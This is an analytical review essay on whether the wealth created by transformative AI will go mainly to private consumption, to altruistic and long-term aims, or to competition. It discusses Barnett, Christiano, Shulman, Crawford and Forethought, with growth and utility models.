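# Will consumption or moral values decide how resources are used after transformative AI?

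## The question and the ideas it rests on

If advanced artificial intelligence makes the world many times richer, people might spend the new wealth on themselves and their families. They might also spend a good part of it on moral aims, such as ending poverty or bringing new happy lives into existence. Or firms, states and AI systems might use it up competing with one another before anyone gets to choose how to spend it. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which is most likely. A useful starting point is a short blog essay by Paul Christiano, who later became known for his research on making AI systems do what people intend.

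Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, described two stories he kept hearing. In one, decision-makers want good lives for themselves, and bargaining among them produces a good world. In the other, some people aim at the good itself and use their influence to bring it about. Someone who believes the bargaining story will want governments to work, markets to be efficient and people to know what really makes them happy. Someone who believes the other will worry more about what future people value and how much influence the altruists among them hold. *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar division. It considers in turn a future in which most people aim at the good, one in which some do, and one in which nobody does.

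In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett claimed that if developers align AI, in the sense of getting it to do what its users want, people will use it mainly to raise their own consumption. He expected only a small part of the new wealth to go to the impartial moral goals that many people in AI safety hope for.

### Where the wealth would come from

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which is roughly how Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016. Growiec and Prettner (2025) quote him in *The Economics of p(doom)* but define it more strictly, as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. Most of the arguments about where wealth will go concern AI close to this stricter definition, which can do nearly all human work.

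Such machines would multiply wealth because they would remove a bottleneck. Today a second loom is of little use without a second weaver. Machines can pile up quickly, workers cannot, and so the scarcity of workers holds output back. As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain, rich countries have got round this since the industrial revolution by making each worker more productive, at a rate of about 2% a year. If machines can do the workers' jobs, including the job of building more machines, growth no longer has to wait for that. In the simplest case output is

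Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, B what one worker produces, and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

The growth rate of the stock of machines then depends on the *saving rate*, which is the share of income that its owners invest in future production instead of consuming. A household that earns $100 and consumes $80 has a saving rate of 20%. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to build half of another machine, and 5% of machines wear out each year. With a saving rate of 20%, the stock grows by 5% a year (half of 20%, less the wear) and doubles in about 14 years. With a saving rate of 50%, it grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four. This growth requires no new inventions, but if engineers also keep raising A, the growth rate itself rises.

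The saving rate in turn depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mostly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mostly on capital. But wage earners' savings still pay for part of the investment, and automation may shrink wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when saving out of income from physical capital and AI labour covers all the investment that further automation needs, a condition they call "automation breakaway". Past that point, automation can continue even if no one saves from wages, and the choice between consuming and investing lies mainly with whoever owns the machines.

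Estimates of the resulting growth are very high by historical standards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several published scenarios, including one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which a fully automated economy settles at 18% annual growth. Growiec and Prettner think growth could approach the rate at which computing hardware has historically improved, 20 to 30% a year.

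Economists agree much less on when any of this might begin. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is a chain with weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a human must still decide which matrix to invert, and in his view the large gains come only after machines have taken over the great majority of such steps. A blog post on the journal version of his article, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), gives the expected delay in its title. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out three scenarios for the years to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. At the low end, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and at the high end, the economy is growing at 15% a year by then.

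The date of full automation matters less than one might think to the question of what people will do with the wealth. Trammell and Korinek show that full automation can happen without a sudden leap in what machines can do. As long as somebody can build a machine for every kind of work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying.

### The long run

At 18% a year an economy grows about 3,900-fold in fifty years, against less than threefold at 2%. Trammell and Korinek report that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output, then, half a century of such growth could take it most of the way to that ceiling. (It need not grow in step, and land or minerals might slow things down earlier. Trammell and Korinek's own calculation with a fixed factor such as land,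 which earns 5% of income, still has automation raising the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.)

So a question about extreme wealth soon becomes a question about space. Christiano wrote that he was mostly concerned with the "very long run", meaning the conditions in which most of the people who will ever live find themselves. Here *the long run* means a time when technology has matured, so that few large improvements remain, and civilisation draws on resources far beyond the Earth. That time may be a long way off, and it is distinct from the decades just after transformative AI arrives. A claim can be true of one period and false of the other.

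Resources are limited even in the long run. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on what very old civilisations might do with their energy, explains that nothing travels faster than light and that the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant matter out of reach. The total a civilisation can ever use depends on how fast its probes fly, but it is always finite, so whatever goes to one purpose is lost to the others. The kind of decision people face does change, however. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy they will never visit. They can't live there or enjoy the view, and Forethought expects most of the benefit from deciding a galaxy's fate to be moral or ideological.

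### What more wealth is worth to its owner

*Diminishing marginal utility* means that each further unit of something adds less to a person's satisfaction than the last. Forethought uses a simple formula in which the satisfaction from food, shelter and luxuries equals the square root of the dollars spent on them. The first $100 yields 10 units of satisfaction, the next $300 yields another 10, and the next $500 yields another 10. A preference is *satiable* if its marginal utility falls so steeply that more resources soon add very little.

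Other preferences may be *linear*, so that twice the resources are always twice as good. Forethought's example is a person who wants simulated copies of herself and gets 0.025 units of satisfaction from every dollar spent on them, however many already exist. Given $10,000, she spends $400 on ordinary comforts, because at that point another dollar of comfort also adds 0.025 units, and she spends the other $9,600 on copies. If she were a thousand times richer, she would still spend $400 on comforts. The rest would go on copies and none on moral causes, even though her ordinary wants are satisfied.

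Someone with a *fixed-share preference* spends the same fraction of her resources on an aim regardless of her wealth or the price. If she gives away 3% of her income, she gives $1,500 when she earns $50,000 and $1.5 million when she earns $50 million. Forethought says such preferences fit how people behave today. They matter a good deal for forecasting, because people who have them give more as they get richer but don't give a larger share.

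The woman who wants more copies of herself has what philosophers call an *indexical preference*, one that refers to its holder. Suppose Ann and Ben each own enough to provide 100 happy years of life. If both simply want happy years to exist, Ann values Ben's spending as much as her own and counts 200 years. If each wants the happy years for themselves, Ann counts only her own 100 and regards Ben's resources as wasted. An indexical preference may or may not be satiable. Wanting a comfortable bed is indexical and satiable, wanting endless copies of oneself is indexical and linear, and wanting as many happy people as possible is linear but not indexical.

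To *discount* the future is to value a benefit less the later it comes. Someone who discounts at 5% a year values a benefit ten years away at about 61% of the same benefit now, and one a century away at less than 1%. At 1% a year, the figures are about 90% and 37%. Economists use *patience* to mean only a low discount rate, so a patient person can be entirely selfish.

Patience shows up in behaviour as saving. Trammell and Korinek use a standard condition for an investor's best plan, which, when the interest rate stays constant, comes down to

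growth rate of consumption = (r − δ) / η,

where r is the interest rate, δ the discount rate, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. (With η = 2, a person who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much from the next dollar.) Let the interest rate be 10% and η be 2. Somebody with a discount rate of 6% will plan for consumption that grows by 2% a year, and somebody with a discount rate of 2% for consumption that grows by 4%. If they start with the same wealth, the patient one has to consume less today to afford this.

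### Two meanings of "consumption"

Economists usually describe people as choosing whatever best satisfies their preferences, whatever those preferences are for. A donation to a malaria charity counts in the same way as a holiday. Forethought's formula, for example, adds up the satisfaction a person gets from comforts, from copies of herself, and from things that everybody values for moral reasons. If consumption means any spending that satisfies a preference, it includes charity, and the prediction that people will use AI for their own consumption is true however they use it, and therefore uninformative.

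Barnett used "consumption" in a narrower sense, and the dispute is only interesting in that sense. From here on, *private consumption* means spending on oneself, one's family and one's friends, whether for comfort, status or anything else wanted for their sake. *Altruistic spending* means spending intended to benefit others or the world at large, without giving the spender special priority. Many cases fall between the two. A donor who pays for a hospital wing and wants her name over the door is doing some of both, and no accounting rule can divide her donation exactly between them.

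Saved money has not yet gone to either consumption or moral causes. A fortune that its owner reinvests for a century may eventually pay for palaces or vaccines, and we can only guess which until the owner or an heir spends it.

A moral aim need not be a good one. A person who devotes a galaxy to spreading a creed is pursuing what she sees as a moral aim, though others may think this wastes the galaxy or does harm.

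### Share of resources and share of value

The share of *resources* that goes to moral aims is easily confused with the share of the future's *value* that comes from those resources, so the two need separate names. Christiano treated them separately in 2013, asking first how prominent altruism would be and then how efficiently altruistic and selfish resources each create value. He admitted that his answer on efficiency was "mostly vague hand-waving".

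The relation between the two is simple arithmetic. Let m be the share of resources devoted to moral aims, and suppose that a unit spent on them creates k times as much value as a unit of private consumption. The share of value that comes from moral aims is then

mk / (mk + 1 − m).

With m at 1% and k at 10, moral aims account for about 9% of the value. They account for half when k is 99 and about 91% when k is 1,000. Christiano suspected that altruistic preferences would produce most of the value even with 1% of the resources, which requires k to be above 99. Someone could therefore accept everything Barnett says about how people will spend their money and still think that nearly all of the value will come from the small share spent on moral aims.

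But nobody can measure k without first deciding what is valuable. Christiano's answer reflects his own values, under which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. A reader who thinks decent lives for people who already exist matter most will put k much lower, perhaps close to one, which makes the two shares nearly the same. The formula also assumes that private consumption does some good on balance. If it caused large-scale suffering, as Barnett thinks it might, the total could be near zero or negative, and a percentage of that total would mean very little.

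### Four views

Barnett expects private consumption to take most of the resources, much as it does now. Christiano expects altruistic values and concern for the distant future to gain influence until they shape most of what happens. Others expect competition to override what people want, whether selfish or moral. Christiano said he often encountered this view and thought it essentially mistaken. Forethought tentatively suggests that people who care mostly about themselves, and only a little about moral aims they share with others, could still strike bargains that give those shared aims a large part of the resources.

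## The view that private consumption will take most resources

People who work on AI safety often speak of aligning AI with "human values", as if success would bring about something morally good. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, replied that the phrase can mean either a moral ideal or whatever people actually want. He thinks developers have plenty of commercial reason to build AI that serves people's wants and very little to build AI that serves the ideal. Employers hire workers to do what the employer needs done, and a worker who insisted on working for all sentient life would have trouble finding a job. Barnett expects people to choose AI on the same basis.

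If so, owning aligned AI is roughly like being much richer, and current household spending suggests how people would use it. Barnett cites a chart of US spending in 2019, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, in which gifts and charity make up 3.1%. Most of the rest goes on housing, vehicles, utilities and other things that people buy for themselves and their families. Growing wealth does not seem to have changed this pattern much, since people today are many times richer than their ancestors of a few centuries ago but have not become highly altruistic. He concludes that a further, much larger rise in wealth will also go mostly on private consumption.

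One of Barnett's examples is population. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, would like there to be vastly more happy people, but hardly anyone has children for that reason. Parents want a family, and Barnett added in a later post that even this wish is becoming less common worldwide. Another example is that most people eat meat, including many who admit in private that they dislike causing animals to suffer. Barnett concludes that when selfish and altruistic wishes conflict in more than a trivial way, people usually act on the selfish ones.

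Barnett also expects people to settle space because they want a return on their investment, rather than out of a duty to fill the universe with happy beings. This example is weaker than the others, partly because a return is income, and its owner still has to decide what to spend it on. An investor on Earth would also wait at least five million years for a return from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away. Even at a discount rate of 0.01% a year, that return is worth practically nothing today. Investment returns could explain settling the solar system and perhaps the nearest stars. Anyone who settles other galaxies will need another motive, though it could be a selfish one, such as wanting their own descendants or copies to live there.

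If everybody is rich, Barnett sees no obvious reason to prefer that they spend their money on each other rather than on themselves. He worries instead about how beings with no money will be treated. For instance, AI systems that can suffer might be more productive or cheaper to train, which he considers at least somewhat likely. Their owners would then have a reason to create suffering on a large scale. Aligned AI systems would probably obey the law, but the law today allows people to eat meat. He therefore regards the moral value of solving alignment as uncertain and possibly negative.

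### What the 3.1% counts

The 3.1% figure appears to be the Bureau's category of "cash contributions". This category made up about 3% to 4% of the average household's spending between 2019 and 2023, so the year Barnett chose was not unusual. But it includes alimony, child support and money sent to students living away from home, along with gifts to churches, charities and political campaigns. Much of that is spending on one's family, so the altruistic share is smaller than 3.1%.

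The category also omits the hours people volunteer, what they leave to charity when they die, and the extra they pay for free-range eggs. The largest omission is tax, which funds pensions, healthcare, disability support and other public social spending. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) report in *Life after work* that this spending has risen in developed countries from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

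Not all of this spending is altruistic, since taxpayers expect to draw many of these benefits themselves one day. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich would have abolished redistribution long ago if they had the power. This suggests that much of the money comes from people who would rather keep it for private consumption and goes to people who use it for the same purpose. Still, some voters support programmes from which they will never benefit. If voters intended even a tenth of a social budget of 25% of GDP to help strangers, that would be 2.5% of GDP, or about as much as households give directly, but private consumption would still take the great majority of spending.

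The growth of social spending is a bigger problem for Barnett's view than its current level. In 2023 he argued that getting richer had not changed what people do with their money. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that countries consistently spend a larger share of GDP on social programmes as they grow richer, and that they expect full automation to raise that share further. Both claims can be true only if social spending is mostly insurance or mostly benefits that recipients vote for themselves. If a fair part of it reflects concern for others, then growing wealth has already raised the share of resources used altruistically.

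### Economic forces in history

The argument from budget figures reflects a view about what drives history. In his replies to comments on the 2023 post, Barnett wrote that people often exaggerate how much moral reasoning has shaped events, and that "mundane economic forces" have mattered much more. He believes that much of what we call morality is a by-product of the ways people coordinate to get along. For example, traders who keep their promises attract more trade, so a trading town may come to value promise-keeping without anybody having thought hard about ethics. A morality with that origin would mostly protect those whose cooperation is useful, and would give people little reason to spend large sums on farm animals or on strangers in the distant future.

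Barnett and colleagues apply this to child labour in their 2025 essay. Traditional farming families put children to work from as young as five because they could not afford not to. Then reapers, steel ploughs and power looms raised output per hour, parents stopped needing their children's wages, and governments set up schools and outlawed most child labour. They accept that politics played a part but say that economic forces "ultimately enabled" the change.

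"Enabled" is accurate, but it does not help their case much. The new wealth made it affordable to keep children out of factories, but people still had to want to do so. Parents who wanted this for their own children were engaging in private consumption in the sense used here, while people who campaigned to ban the labour of other people's children were not. The episode therefore fits Barnett's view that moral change comes only after economic change and, equally well, the more hopeful view that people act on moral wishes once they can afford to.

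Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further and claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, fixed the course of civilisation in advance. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, so they have a commercial interest in people believing this. They argue that inventions appear once conditions allow, whoever is around to make them. They cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886 on different continents. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, both had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

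Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, answered them in a guest essay, *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total technological determinism and holds that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. But much of this dispute isn't relevant to how people will use their wealth. Even if all societies must end up with the same technologies, they may use them for different things. Barnett and his co-authors mention that the Aztecs and the Spanish worshipped different gods, and they list monumental stone architecture among the achievements the two shared. Both peoples used much of that stone for temples and churches. Similar economies produced a surplus in each place, and religion influenced what people built with it.

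There is also evidence that moral beliefs influence economic choices, not only the reverse. The IMF's *Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy* (2025) presents the economist Benjamin Enke's case for bringing moral psychology into economics. It describes people's economic preferences, including how much redistribution they want, as shaped by moral beliefs that differ between groups. Voters' moral outlooks in turn affect elections and legislation. Barnett could reply that economic conditions produced those beliefs in the first place. But it is still too simple to ask whether economic or moral forces are larger, because what people demand in a market depends partly on what they think is right.

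### AI systems as products and as consumers

In April 2024 Barnett extended the argument to AI consciousness. He disputes the view that aligned AI would lead to a better future because at least some humans want more conscious beings to exist. He finds little sign of such a wish. Apart from having children, he says, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as they do with animals raised for meat. If AI systems exist to produce goods for human consumers, whether they are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious or unconscious systems work more efficiently. He expects the answer to be much the same whether or not alignment succeeds, so he doubts that alignment would lead to more consciousness as a by-product of production.

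This depends on the size of the cost difference. Suppose conscious workers produce goods 30% more cheaply than unconscious ones. A firm that avoids them for moral reasons will lose customers, and Barnett's rule about non-trivial conflicts applies. If the difference is a hundredth of a percent, even a weak moral preference, or a law that few people care much about, could be enough to keep firms from using conscious workers. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any sufficiently complex mind, in which case firms might have no unconscious alternative.

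AI systems might also have their own money. Barnett mentioned in 2023 that they could become consumers, though his argument then was mainly about humans. In the 2024 post, he expects even unaligned systems to have preferences somewhat like ours, because developers train them largely on human writing. He also doesn't think a human's wish for a luxury watch is clearly worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, provided someone gets satisfaction from it. On this view, private consumption could take most resources even if humans lost control of them.

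*Life after work* describes a different arrangement, in which humans keep the income. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and live very well off an economy in which migrants do most of the work. Trillions of digital workers and robots would take the migrants' place. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if output and US tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every retired adult more than $150,000 a year. The essay treats the digital workers and robots as tireless servants and doesn't discuss whether they might suffer, a possibility Barnett had taken seriously two years earlier.

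### The exchange under the 2023 post

One commenter, apparently Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worried more about mistakes than selfishness. He found the way most people form their moral views frightening, and would rather make humanity better at philosophy before making it less selfish. He also suggested to Barnett that a million years from now, people would have satisfied their selfish wants, and most of the remaining resources would go to moral aims, which can absorb any amount.

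Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish wants run out. He wrote that we are much richer than our ancestors, but it isn't obvious that we give away a larger fraction of our income. He called this a complicated debate.

The commenter also asked why economic forces should favour selfish uses. Competition may reward people who are good at acquiring resources, but once the rush is over, the winners can do as they like. Barnett replied that most people are selfish now, but the winners may not resemble the average person who enters the competition. The commenter also feared that civilisation would waste its resources on wars, displays of status and competitive races. Barnett thought this possible but unlikely, because past competition has, if anything, raised total consumption by encouraging innovation.

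Barnett and Dai both have a low opinion of ordinary morality. In more recent comments, Dai calls it largely a game for status and says that most people lack both the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He fears that AI will do little to help, since developers train it on tasks with plenty of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers neither. Barnett expects morality to have little influence on spending because it is shallow, and Dai worries for the same reason about what would happen if it had a lot.

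Another commenter imagined a library containing the solution to every alignment problem, and asked which books people would borrow. In Barnett's view, they would borrow the one on becoming a quadrillionaire rather than the one on doing the most good. The commenter added that this would matter in the long run only if people's tastes in books did not improve on their own.

Barnett thought his underlying disagreement with his first critic was probably about how much the future will resemble the past. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) similarly attribute debates about AI's future in general largely to philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That seems right about much of this exchange, but predicting the far future from today's budgets also depends on more specific assumptions, which can be examined separately.

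### From today's budgets to the far future

The inference needs more than stable preferences. Two households can spend identically today, keep exactly the same preferences forever, and still spend very differently once they are rich. Suppose each has $100,000 and spends $97,000 on itself and $3,000 on moral aims. A household divides its money well when the last dollar on each side is worth the same to it. For the first household, let that condition be

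1/c² = v/m²,

where c is private consumption, m is moral spending and v measures how much the household cares about moral aims. Both kinds of spending lose their worth at the same rate, so the household gives 3% however rich it becomes. For the second household, let the condition be

1/c² = w/m,

with w chosen to fit the same $3,000. Here doubling private consumption cuts the worth of the next private dollar to a quarter, while doubling moral spending cuts the worth of the next moral dollar only to a half. With ten times the money, this household gives about 20% of it. With a hundred times the money it gives about 58%, and with a thousand times, about 84%.

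Barnett's comparison with our ancestors could distinguish these households, which a single year's budget cannot, so the comparison matters more to his case than the 3.1%. If the typical family were like the second household, a tenfold rise in income should have made charitable giving very conspicuous by now, but household budgets do not show this. This supports Barnett's view, though a long series of figures on giving, which he does not provide, would make the evidence stronger, and the growth of public social spending may be evidence against it.

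This view also depends on prices staying roughly as they are. People who dislike animal suffering but still eat meat do so because stopping would mean spending more money, enjoying their food less and going to more trouble. If AI made a perfect substitute that was almost free, they might buy it without any change in their preferences. Barnett accepts that avoiding suffering may become cheap, and warns only against assuming that it will.

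This view also depends on households continuing to make these decisions separately. A donor today pays the full cost of her gift, which does little good relative to the size of the problem. If people instead made the kind of bargain Forethought describes, today's budgets would be a poor guide to what they would choose together.

Barnett's inference also holds only if whoever ends up with the wealth is about as selfish as people are on average now. Households like the average American one of 2019 are unlikely to own most of the machines or galaxies. The owners may be a few founders, their heirs, governments or AI systems, and any of these might be more or less generous than the average household.

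The owners may also change what they want. Barnett is probably right that most consumers have no interest in revising their preferences through philosophical reflection, but his own forecasts include other ways people could change. Barnett and colleagues expect that people may augment their brains, upload their minds and acquire new senses, and in *The future of AI is already written* they add that people might learn to shape their emotional states precisely. Someone who could do that might make herself more generous, more content with what she has, or greedier. Earlier generations' spending on housing and cars would be a poor guide to which she would choose.

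## The view that altruistic and long-term values will prevail

Barnett's forecast holds only if the later owners of the world's wealth want roughly what people want now. But in *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano's median expectation was a future "much more altruistic than the present".

### Selection among agents who plan

Natural selection favours whatever survives and spreads. It is tempting to conclude that it favours selfishness, but Christiano points out that an altruist who thinks ahead has the same reasons as an egoist to stay alive and gather resources. Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and her rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would be foolish to start making people happy while he claims every free star. She will claim stars too, or join with others to stop him, and create the happy people later. While the stars are still up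 for grabs the two of them behave in much the same way, so selection has no reason to prefer him. (A general version of this claim later became known as the strategy-stealing assumption.)

Christiano offers two explanations for why selfish drives have done well so far. One is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from an outcome in the distant future. They act on hunger, lust and ambition, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives that had this effect. He sees a similar pattern in organisations, where those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means find it hard to expand without compromising their purpose.

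The other explanation is that people cannot reliably pass on their values. Children often disagree with their parents. The founder of a charitable foundation has to leave it to staff, who hire more staff, and over generations its aims drift back towards those of the people it can hire. A far-sighted altruist might therefore gain a great deal of influence but have almost no effect on how her successors use it.

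Machine intelligence could remove both obstacles if people learn to build successors that plan over long periods and have the values their makers chose. The people who care most about the distant future would then try hardest to shape it. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, a claim economists have modelled formally, and people who care about government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win victories today. He expects preferences about "what happens to me" to die out over a thousand years.

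This last step is weaker than the others. Christiano limits it to a narrow conception of personal identity, which is necessary because a patient person can still be entirely selfish. His argument gives good reason to expect short-term wants to lose influence, but much less reason to expect the same of selfish wants.

A commenter on the essay said it also assumed that humans would build these long-range planners soon, give them altruistic values while humans still had such values themselves, and make them able to compete with systems that don't plan this way. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He put the chance that people would handle it above 50% but not as high as 90%. The commenter also worried that planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against machines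 that run on a jumble of rules of thumb.

AI systems built since then lend this worry some support. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), language models succeed because they adapt to context, and their answers to different prompts may imply different and even inconsistent values. The paper treats this as a way of keeping intelligence flexible rather than a flaw that a superintelligence would eliminate. If that is right, AI successors may be no better than a foundation's staff at keeping to one purpose for a thousand years. They do have an advantage over the staff, because anyone with a model's files can copy it exactly.

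### What people want from the distant future

If short-term wants do lose their influence, Christiano expects the remaining preferences to resemble people's stated moral views. His evidence is informal, and he says it comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. He finds that when people talk about the far future, they reason in ways that tend to produce praiseworthy answers, even when nobody will hold them to account. They rarely want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and they dislike the idea of locking in values that nobody has thought through. Those who favour their own nation or family still want people to flourish, and he regards this partiality as only a modest distortion of wanting everyone to flourish.

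People can profess altruistic values without giving anything up, and Barnett's example of people who dislike animal suffering but still eat meat is a reason not to rely on what they say. But the example applies less to decisions about distant galaxies. A person who gives up meat loses something she enjoys every day, while the owner of a galaxy she will never visit loses very little by using it generously.

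Christiano did not expect everyone to agree. He guessed that if people bargained successfully, a future shaped by a mix of their long-term preferences would be worse than one shaped by his own values, perhaps 10 times worse but probably not 1,000 times worse.

### How much settlers would sacrifice

Christiano's altruists have to keep up with their rivals while they wait. Five months earlier, Carl Shulman had estimated how hard this would be in space settlement, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

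Both the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would send out self-replicating probes, which need an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data. An instruction to start creating good lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to that. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, they would fall behind the Locusts by a hundredth of a light year, which is far less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars and matters less than the effects of meteorites and supernovae.

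These numbers are illustrations, not engineering estimates, but they leave a lot of room for error. If the true penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light years behind after the same journey, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

The argument requires the reachable universe to be finite. In endless space, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would eventually defeat the Eudaimonians, because the Locusts' faster probes would get round theirs and enclose them. Cosmic expansion limits what anyone can reach, so the race ends before this happens. The Eudaimonians must also be willing to behave like Locusts for a very long time, and even to dismantle solar systems for fuel when that wins more territory than it uses up. They can stop sooner than the Locusts, since they have no reason to burn the last systems they reach. Shulman notes that if each side ended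 up with half the universe, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

A commenter, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, agreed, provided the settlers had enough foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. Another commenter raised two harder problems. Settlers may have to use most of their resources for defence, and somebody has to write the instruction in the first place despite gaining nothing from it. Shulman's figures show that providing good lives would barely slow a settler down, so a civilisation that wants to provide them can do so. The figures don't show how many civilisations will want to, and on that question he relied partly on existing trends against cruelty continuing.

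### Fanatics can be patient too

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's case into three premises and disputes each one. The premises are that people who care about the distant future will have the most influence over it, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that the future will be good if both of these are true.

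Crawford grants the first premise to begin with and models how groups spread. If x is a group's share of the population, f the rate at which the group spreads and F the average rate for everybody, then

dx/dt = x(f − F),

so a group's share rises as long as it spreads faster than average. Suppose that people with values like Christiano's start as 1% of the population, that everyone else cares only about the short term, and that the first group spreads 50% faster per year. It reaches 10% of the population in about five years and 60% in about ten. With an advantage of only 10%, Crawford says it reaches 5% within seven years, but his equation gives about 17. Either way, it eventually becomes nearly everybody.

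Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, such as religious extremists or ethnic supremacists, who also care strongly about the future. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread 20% faster than Christiano's group. Christiano's group now peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics make up about half the population, and falls back to roughly 1% by the twentieth step.

Crawford admits it is implausible that one fanatical group would stay ahead for so long. In an appendix he models ten such groups that take turns spreading very fast and decline in between. Christiano's group overtakes all of them, even though one of them is always spreading faster than it is. The outcome depends on average growth rates over a long period, and nobody knows what those will be. Concern for all beings may be more attractive than fanaticism in peaceful and prosperous times, but Nazism and Maoism grew quickly in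 frightening times. A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Fanatics are worse at compromise, so they have fewer allies, but they are more willing to seize power by force.

Crawford objects to the first premise because people who care about the distant future may be too cautious to shape it. They know how much is at stake and how little they understand, including about their own values, so they will hesitate to do anything drastic, while someone with short-term aims may not. He gives the example of Donald Trump, whom he describes as probably a short-termist, and whose withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

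The example shows that short-sighted people can affect the distant future, but Christiano's claim was about who deliberately shapes it. An accidental effect pushes the future in no particular direction, and patient people have centuries to correct it. Crawford's point is much stronger for irreversible decisions. If an impatient ruler uses AI to make her own position permanent, patient people will not have a thousand years to change the outcome.

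Crawford's last objection is that the right people might gain control and still fail, either by building AI that doesn't share their values or by building AI that does and later deciding those values were mistaken. He concludes that we have no principled way to put a probability on the future being good. That seems too strong as a reply to Christiano, who claimed only that some outcomes were more likely than others. Fanatics are still a serious problem for Christiano, because the argument from patience applies to them as much as to altruists.

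### Would people come to agree about what is good?

If reflection led everyone to the same moral view, it would matter much less who won. Even a dictator might think hard, discover what was good and do it. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), don't believe this, though they report that a surprising number of their early readers did. In response to Christiano's argument from patience, they say that people who don't discount the future may be selfish or follow a mistaken ideology, and that someone may settle the major decisions before patience gives anyone an advantage.

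Moral convergence would lead to a good future only if most people with power reached an accurate moral view and were motivated to act on it. The motive Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind is a desire to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be something unexpected. Someone who gives to the poor lacks this motive if they would carry on after learning that another cause was better.

People already agree on a lot, which is one reason for hope, but this agreement may not last once they can pursue their final aims directly. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support curing malaria today. If they could design minds, the first might create uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see no value in that.

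Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Where moral views have improved, it was often because wronged people organised and protested. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this will not help digital minds designed never to complain. It is also uncertain whether the world's values are converging. *Convergence and Compromise* cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev which found that the values of Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over forty years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality, though Moorhouse and MacAskill had not checked its methods.

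Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which might settle many disputes, but only if people wanted the advice. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, you would give the money to strangers instead. Most people would still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to choose AI advisers who help them act on the views they already hold, much as politicians choose human advisers.

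Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is meant to work whether or not there are objective moral truths. *Moral realism* is the view that such truths exist and do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it is correct, careful thinkers could converge on these truths, and some of those thinkers might be AIs. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that if some moral judgments hold universally, an AI capable of open reflection could reach some of them too, at least until AI far surpasses humans in moral ability. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the truth would probably seem alien to most people and far from anything they wanted to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn the moral truth, as they may already avoid lectures about giving to charity. If it doesn't, they may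 accept the truth without changing what they do.

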